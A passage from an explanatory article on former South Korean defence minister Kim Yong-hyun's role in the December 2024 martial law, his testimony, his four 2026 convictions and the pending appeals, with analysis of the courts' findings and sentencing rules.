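Most of what is known about his other orders comes from the prosecutors. They say police closed the Assembly's gates at about 22:47 but began letting lawmakers through again at 23:06. Yoon had made the army chief of staff, Park An-soo, martial law commander, and Kim had him ask the national police chief, Jo Ji-ho, to send more officers and close the Assembly completely under the decree. From 23:37 the police sealed the compound with 28 riot squads and 168 buses. The Constitutional Court found that some lawmakers climbed over the walls and others never got in.

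According to the prosecutors, Kim telephoned Lee and told him to block the Assembly so that it could not pass a motion to end martial law. Lee's command, which Kim had once led, sent in 136 armed men from its 1st Security Group and 76 military police.

The prosecutors allege that he was in a reception room in the presidential office when he also ordered Kwak to send special forces. They say he told Kwak to keep the number of lawmakers below 150, and to open the door, go inside and take the lawmakers out. About 15 soldiers from the 707th Special Mission Group, an elite unit, broke two windows with hammers and climbed in. Another 38, from an airborne brigade, forced a rear entrance.

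Prosecutors attribute the most violent words of the night to Yoon, not Kim. They say Yoon told Lee to break down the door and drag people out even if his men had to shoot, and suggested an axe to Kwak. Yoon has denied trying to stop the vote and says the troops were there to keep order, but commanders gave the Assembly and investigators a different account, according to Michigan Public (2025).

The Constitutional Court found that Kim told Yeo to locate 14 people in case arrests became necessary. The criminal court went further in February 2026, finding that Kim had read Yeo a list of 14 people to arrest. The list included the Assembly's speaker, Woo Won-shik; the Democratic leader, Lee Jae-myung; and the leader of Yoon's own party, Han Dong-hoon. A recently retired chief justice was also a target.

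The list became public through Hong Jang-won, then second in command at the National Intelligence Service, and was a central issue at Yoon's impeachment trial, according to Asia News Network's *Former South Korea deputy spy chief at center of 'politician arrest' note* (2025). The Constitutional Court found that Yeo had asked Hong to help trace the people on it. Prosecutors say that as the vote approached, Kim told Yeo to detain Woo, Lee and Han first. At 00:38 Yeo's head of investigations passed the order to the arrest teams, who were told in their group chat to use handcuffs but caught none of the three.

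At the election commission, soldiers controlled the entrance, took the phones of staff on night duty and photographed the computer systems. Prosecutors say counterintelligence and special forces troops set out to remove the servers. The commission kept its servers. The Defence Ministry counted about 1,500 soldiers mobilised that night, while prosecutors counted more than 4,700 soldiers and police officers.

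The Assembly began its session at 00:48, and shortly after 01:00 all 190 lawmakers present voted to end martial law. Prosecutors say that after the vote Kim repeatedly telephoned Lee on Yoon's orders to ask why the troops could not get into the chamber. The February judges found that Kim had also discussed countermeasures with Noh, and that neither he nor Yoon had set a time for withdrawing the troops. Yoon announced at 04:27 that he would lift martial law, and the cabinet approved this about three minutes later. The Constitutional Court credited the quick vote to citizens who resisted and to soldiers and police who carried out their orders half-heartedly.

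### Kim's own account

Kim gave his account to the Constitutional Court on 23 January 2025, as the first witness in Yoon's impeachment trial. He answered Yoon's lawyers freely, then tried to refuse the Assembly's questions because he was facing a criminal trial. The acting chief justice, Moon Hyung-bae, warned him that judges tend to find such a witness less credible. Kim agreed to answer after a short break.

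Kim took much of the responsibility himself and played down Yoon's. Yoon's lawyer asked whether Kim had proposed mobilising as many as 50,000 or 60,000 troops while the president wanted only a small number as a warning, and Kim said yes, according to the Asia Business Daily's *At the 4th Impeachment Trial*. Free Malaysia Today's *Yoon never intended martial law, says jailed ex-defence minister* (2025) reported that he also confirmed proposing to send units to the Democratic Party's headquarters and a left-wing polling firm. This testimony supported Yoon's claim that he had never wanted full military rule. It did not help Kim, which may make it more believable, but he was also defending an old friend who was in the courtroom and questioning him directly.

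Kim denied that troops were meant to stop lawmakers from voting, or that the decree's ban on political activity was intended to obstruct a vote to lift martial law. He accepted that he had ordered people to be pulled out of the building, but said he had meant *yowon* (agents or personnel), not *euiwon* (lawmakers), which sounds similar in Korean. Soldiers and Assembly staff were pushing one another, he said, and "there could be a crush accident", according to the Asia Business Daily's *Kim Yong-hyun Claims, "I Ordered to Pull Out 'Agents,' Not 'Members'"*. Several Democratic lawmakers responded by introducing themselves online as "National Assembly agents".

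Kwak rejected the explanation less than two weeks later. According to The Korea Times (2025), he said that Yoon had told him by telephone to drag out the people inside, and that no agents were in the building at the time because the 707th went in afterwards. He added that nobody had instructed him to "maintain order". Kwak was describing a call from Yoon, so his timing does not by itself disprove Kim's account of his own order. The alleged instruction to keep the number below 150 is more damaging. If Kim gave it, he must have meant lawmakers, because soldiers and staff do not count towards a vote. The February judges found that the special forces had orders from Yoon and Kim to force out those inside and keep others from entering.

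### Resignation and arrest

Opposition lawmakers filed a motion to impeach Kim after the Assembly's vote. He offered to resign and apologised for the confusion and worry that martial law had caused. He said that every soldier involved had acted on his instructions and that he took full responsibility. He also defended the operation at the election commission, saying he had sent troops there to find out whether the fraud claims needed investigating.

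Yoon accepted the resignation on 5 December, and the Assembly never voted on the motion against Kim. His deputy, Kim Seon-ho, became acting minister. According to Yang, the ministry had never operated under an acting minister before.

Prosecutors arrested Kim on 8 December. They charged him with insurrection and abuse of power on 27 December, making him the first person to face trial over martial law, as The Korea Times reported in *Ex-defense minister indicted on insurrection charges in martial law probe* (2024).

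## What have the courts decided, and what does he answer?

The Seoul Central District Court convicted Kim four times between February and June 2026, in cases concerning the insurrection, a secure phone and destroyed documents, drone flights over Pyongyang, and a leaked list of intelligence agents. Such cases can go on to the High Court, which can reconsider both the facts and the sentence, and then to the Supreme Court, which deals mainly with questions of law. Prosecutors can also appeal to the High Court for a longer term. By 4 December 2026 the High Court had ruled on Kim's drone case, and the press had reported no final judgment in any of the four.

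### Insurrection

On 19 February 2026 the district court sentenced Kim to 30 years in prison for performing important duties in an insurrection. Under the Criminal Act, the leader of an insurrection, in this case Yoon, faces death or life imprisonment. People who help plan or command it, or perform other important duties, face death, life imprisonment or at least five years in prison. Thirty years is the longest fixed term a court can normally give for one offence. According to Financial News (2026), Noh Sang-won received 18 years at the same hearing, and the former national police chief, Jo Ji-ho, received 12.

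To convict, the judges had to find both a riot and an aim of subverting the constitution. The Supreme Court interpreted these terms in 1997, when it upheld the convictions of Chun Doo-hwan and other officers for their seizure of power. It held that a riot can be force or threats serious enough to disturb the peace of a region. It also held that the aim can be to stop a constitutional body, such as the National Assembly, from working properly for a considerable time, even if nobody means to abolish it.

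The case against Kim rests largely on his orders that night, including the list of 14 people to arrest, and on the plan for the election commission that he and Noh devised. The judges found that the defendants had at least conditional intent, meaning they foresaw that they might be taking part in such acts and accepted that possibility.

Kim's lawyers contest both parts of the offence. The newspaper Edaily reported on 3 November 2026 that they told the High Court there was no aim to subvert the constitution and no riot, and that the investigation was unlawful. The last argument could matter even if the judges reject the other two, because South Korean courts cannot use evidence that investigators gathered illegally.

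Yoon made similar points two days later in a 79-minute closing statement, according to *사형 구형받은 尹 "내란 아냐" 항변…내년 1월 26일 선고(종합)* (홍 and 이, 2026). He said he had expected from the start that the Assembly would demand an end to martial law, and had wanted only to alert the public to a national crisis. He also said martial law had ended within hours without casualties, and that he had had neither the means nor a reason to disable the Assembly or the election commission for long.

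The short duration of martial law is a fair point under the 1997 test, but judges have to consider what the men intended as well as what they achieved, and resistance helped end it quickly. It is also harder for Kim than for Yoon to say that he expected the Assembly to carry on as usual, because Kim drafted the decree that banned its activities.

Yoon's lawyers also pointed to the acquittals of two officers, one from the Capital Defense Command's military police and one from the Defense Intelligence Command. These verdicts may help Kim less than they seem to, because a subordinate can lack criminal intent when the person giving the orders has it, and the February judges found that Kim had hidden part of his purpose from the commanders. The High Court is due to rule on 26 January 2027.

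### The phone and the destroyed documents

In the second case, Kim was charged with obstruction of official duties by deception and incitement to destroy evidence. Newspim reported that, according to prosecutors, he obtained a secure phone from the Presidential Security Service on 2 December 2024, before martial law, by pretending he would use it himself, and then passed it to Noh. Prosecutors also say that after martial law ended, he told an aide named Yang to destroy all documents related to it.

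The district court found him guilty of both charges on 19 May 2026 and sentenced him to three years. The special counsel had sought five. The Asia Business Daily's *Former Minister Kim Yonghyun Sentenced to 3 Years in First Trial* gives the judges' reasons. They held that the PSS was still responsible for the security of its encrypted phones after issuing them, so giving one to an unauthorised person obstructed its work. Kim had run the service and knew the rules. On the documents, they found that he knew by then that he faced criminal complaints and impeachment, and could expect to be prosecuted.

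Kim's lawyers appealed, arguing that no regulation prohibited giving secure phones to civilians and that nobody had proved Kim meant to pass this one to Noh, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Former Defense Minister Kim Yonghyun Denies Guilt in Second Trial*. The argument about intent is stronger. Even if the rules allowed civilians to have such phones, Kim could still have deceived the service about who would use this one. But if he had requested it for himself and decided only later to give it away, the request would not have been a deception.

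South Korean law does not punish suspects for destroying evidence against themselves, but it can punish them for getting somebody else to do it. Kim's lawyers answered the charge over the documents by saying that Yang had not intended to destroy evidence, so Kim could not have incited him to commit that crime. The judges' reported reasons deal with what Kim knew, and an aide may well have known less about the coming investigation. But an order to destroy every paper about martial law, just after the Assembly had voted it down, was not routine.

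Kim addressed the High Court himself on 11 August 2026 and said there had been "no deception or falsehood whatsoever". The special counsel again asked for a five-year sentence. The special counsel's team said that Kim had damaged the state's secure communications and destroyed the most important evidence about the insurrection. It also complained that he had asked seven times for the judges in the first trial to be replaced and had used the courtroom for political statements. The court set another hearing for 1 September, and the press had reported no appeal ruling by 4 December.

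The defence also says the special counsel charged Kim in haste, without a proper investigation, to stop him from going free when his detention period ran out. A South Korean court can normally hold a defendant for up to six months before the first verdict, but new charges can lead to a new detention warrant. A court issued a third warrant for Kim on 24 December 2025, according to *12·3 비상계엄 선포부터 尹 '일반이적' 2심 선고까지* (이, 2026). The complaint raises a real concern about successive charges, but it is irrelevant to whether Kim obtained the phone by deception or had the papers destroyed. The trial judges rejected his claims of improper prosecution and double jeopardy (being tried twice for the same act).

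### Drones over Pyongyang

In October 2024 North Korea accused the South of flying drones over its capital three times to drop propaganda leaflets. Kim, who had been minister for about a month, gave a vague denial, and his ministry then said it could neither confirm nor deny the flights, according to Michigan Public's *Ousted South Korean President Yoon given prison term for drone flights* (2026). Tension rose sharply, but the two armies did not clash.

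The special counsel charged Kim, Yoon and Yeo In-hyung on 10 November 2025 with benefiting the enemy and abuse of power. Benefiting the enemy, which some reports call general treason, means harming South Korea's military interests or giving an enemy a military advantage. The special counsel alleged that the three men had sent the drones to provoke an attack that would justify martial law, and that one drone had crashed near Pyongyang and exposed military secrets. The abuse of power charge was for making soldiers carry out the operation.

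A memo on Yeo's phone was among the main evidence. It discussed hitting targets that would force the North to respond, and named Pyongyang and nuclear facilities, according to 최 (2026), in *내란특검, '평양 무인기 尹' 2심도 징역 30년 구형*. It also contained ideas for keeping a low-level drone conflict going. The memo is stronger evidence of Yeo's thinking than of Kim's, and the public cannot easily judge what else connected the two because the court heard the case in closed session.

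On 12 June 2026 the district court sentenced Kim to 30 years. The judges found that he had planned and led the operation and that Yoon had approved it from the start. They said the two men had used the armed forces to prepare for martial law and had harmed South Korea's military interests, partly by exposing its capabilities to the North. The special counsel had asked the district court to sentence Kim to 25 years, but asked the High Court for 30 after the district court imposed that sentence.

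Yoon's lawyers said the flights were a response to the thousands of balloons carrying rubbish North Korea had sent south, and warned that a conviction would damage national security. The argument would also help Kim if it were right. South Korea had a genuine grievance over the balloons, and a government can have good reasons for keeping a military response secret. But such a response is normally meant to make the other side stop, whereas Yeo's memo describes ways to make the North react and prolong the conflict. Both courts found that the operation served Yoon's plans for martial law.

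On 4 December the High Court cut Kim's sentence to 23 years. It interpreted benefiting the enemy more narrowly than the district court had, requiring actual harm to the country's military interests, according to The Korea Times' *Ex-President Yoon gets reduced 23-year term over NK drone incursion charges* (2026). The danger of an armed clash was not enough by itself. The judges also found too little proof that the defendants had intended to leak secrets such as the drones' flight paths, 박 reported in *윤석열 '평양 무인기' 2심에서 징역 23년, 7년 줄었다* (2026).

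The court therefore acquitted the men on some of the counts on which they had been convicted in June, but it did not clear them of benefiting the enemy. Press accounts differ on whether the operation caused actual harm to military interests. 박 wrote that it had not. *尹锡悦涉“无人机事件”案二审被判有期徒刑23年* (张 and 孙, 2026) reports that the court upheld Yoon's conviction and found that the operation had harmed those interests in several ways. The second account fits the outcome better, because the court's own test required actual harm. The judges seem to have rejected some kinds of harm, such as the mere risk of a clash, and accepted others.

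The High Court also treated the drone flights as one act that broke two laws, so it had to sentence under the law with the heavier penalty. The district court had counted the offences separately, which allows a longer maximum sentence. The change probably made less difference than the acquittals, because abuse of power carries at most five years, while benefiting the enemy carries from three years to life.

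The High Court upheld the finding that Kim meant the operation to provoke the North, and called this "highly reprehensible". In his first speech as minister, Kim had promised to punish any North Korean provocation, and two courts have now found that he tried to cause one within weeks. The special counsel did not think that Kim Yong-dae, the general who commanded the drone unit, had shared the political aim, so he charged the general with lesser offences than Kim Yong-hyun. The general received a suspended sentence. On the day of the ruling, neither Yoon's side nor the special counsel had confirmed whether they would appeal to the Supreme Court.

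### The list of agents

In the fourth case, the district court found that Kim passed a list of about 40 Defense Intelligence Command agents to Noh in October and November 2024. The agents were to form a unit that would investigate alleged election fraud under martial law. Noh, a civilian, had no right to the names. Kim was charged with leaking military secrets under the Military Criminal Act, according to SBS Star's *Former Defense Minister Kim Yong-hyun Sentenced to 3 Years in Prison* (2026).

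The court sentenced Kim to three years in prison on 19 June 2026. The special counsel had again sought five, as Xinhua's *S. Korea's ex-defense minister sentenced to 3 years in prison* (2026) reported. The judges said Kim had used the military chain of command and played a "decisive role" in getting the agents' personal information to Noh, according to The Korea Times. They also called the offence "one of the driving forces" behind martial law, as quoted in Hürriyet Daily News' *Ex-minister in S Korea jailed for martial law fiasco role*.

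That may overstate the list's importance, since Yoon could have declared martial law without it. But he gave election fraud as one of his reasons, and investigating it required people. The list provided them before there was any emergency that might have justified using secret agents against election officials.

Courts had already convicted Noh of receiving the agents' data. He claimed that the agents were selected to prevent mass defections, but the High Court rejected this because of his earlier statements and his actions at the time, according to Financial News' *Former Defense Intelligence Commander Sangwon Noh Again Gets Two Years in Prison* (2026). The Supreme Court made his two-year sentence final on 12 May 2026, in its first ruling on the martial law affair, according to The Asia Business Daily. His sentence can't be used to gauge Kim's, because it also covers the money and gift certificates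 he took from officers who wanted promotion.

Kim called the judgment against him "wrong" in a statement through his lawyers and signalled that he would appeal. The press had reported no appeal ruling by 4 December.

### When did the planning begin?

The February and June judgments disagree about how early Yoon was planning martial law. A decision on 1 December 2024 could have followed preparations that began in September, but the February judges also thought that Yoon's earlier remarks to Kim over dinner might have been mere complaints. If Yoon approved a risky operation against North Korea in October to give himself grounds for martial law, he was already doing much more than complaining.

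The other rulings support the earlier date, at least for Kim. The court that convicted him over the list found that in October and November he passed on agents' names for a unit that would work under martial law. The Asia Business Daily reported that, a week before the insurrection verdict, the High Court ruled in Noh's case that forming this unit was part of the preparations for martial law and was itself unlawful. The December ruling on the drones also leaves in place the link between the October flights and martial law.

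The judges' explanation in February was that Kim prepared the election unit separately. This is barely possible, but it would mean that Kim, as defence minister, organised secret agents for an emergency that President Yoon had not yet decided to declare. The drone findings make the explanation harder to believe because they involve Yoon as well.

Each court makes its own findings from the evidence before it, so the insurrection appeal judges do not have to adopt the drone court's dates. The papers that Kim had his aide destroy might have shown who was planning what, and when. Without them, judges have had to rely on phone memos, appointments and the memories of officers who faced charges themselves. The February judges used the later date, a decision in December, and still sentenced Kim to 30 years.

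### How the prison terms combine

Kim's latest known sentences are 30, 23, three and three years. They total 59 years, but no court has imposed a 59-year sentence.

If one court tries several crimes together, it normally gives a single sentence. The Criminal Act lets the judges raise the maximum for the most serious offence by up to half, with a limit of 50 years for a fixed term. Separate trials produce separate sentences, which a convict generally serves one after another once they are final. But once one sentence is final, judges sentencing the same person for other crimes committed before then must consider what would have been fair if all the crimes had been tried together, so that the total doesn't depend on how the trials were divided. They can reduce the later sentence or waive it.

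Yoon, for example, already had a final seven-year term for obstructing officials and other offences, and 박 reported that the High Court took it into account when sentencing him in the drone appeal. The press had reported no such final term for Kim. As Kim's cases end, a judgment in one could therefore lower the sentence in another.

Three judges, Lee Seung-cheol, Cho Jin-goo and Kim Min-a, heard the insurrection appeal and the opening of Kim's appeal in the case about the phone and documents. Kim is 67, and the 23-year sentence in the drone case alone would keep him in prison until his late eighties unless a higher court shortens it or he receives parole or a pardon.
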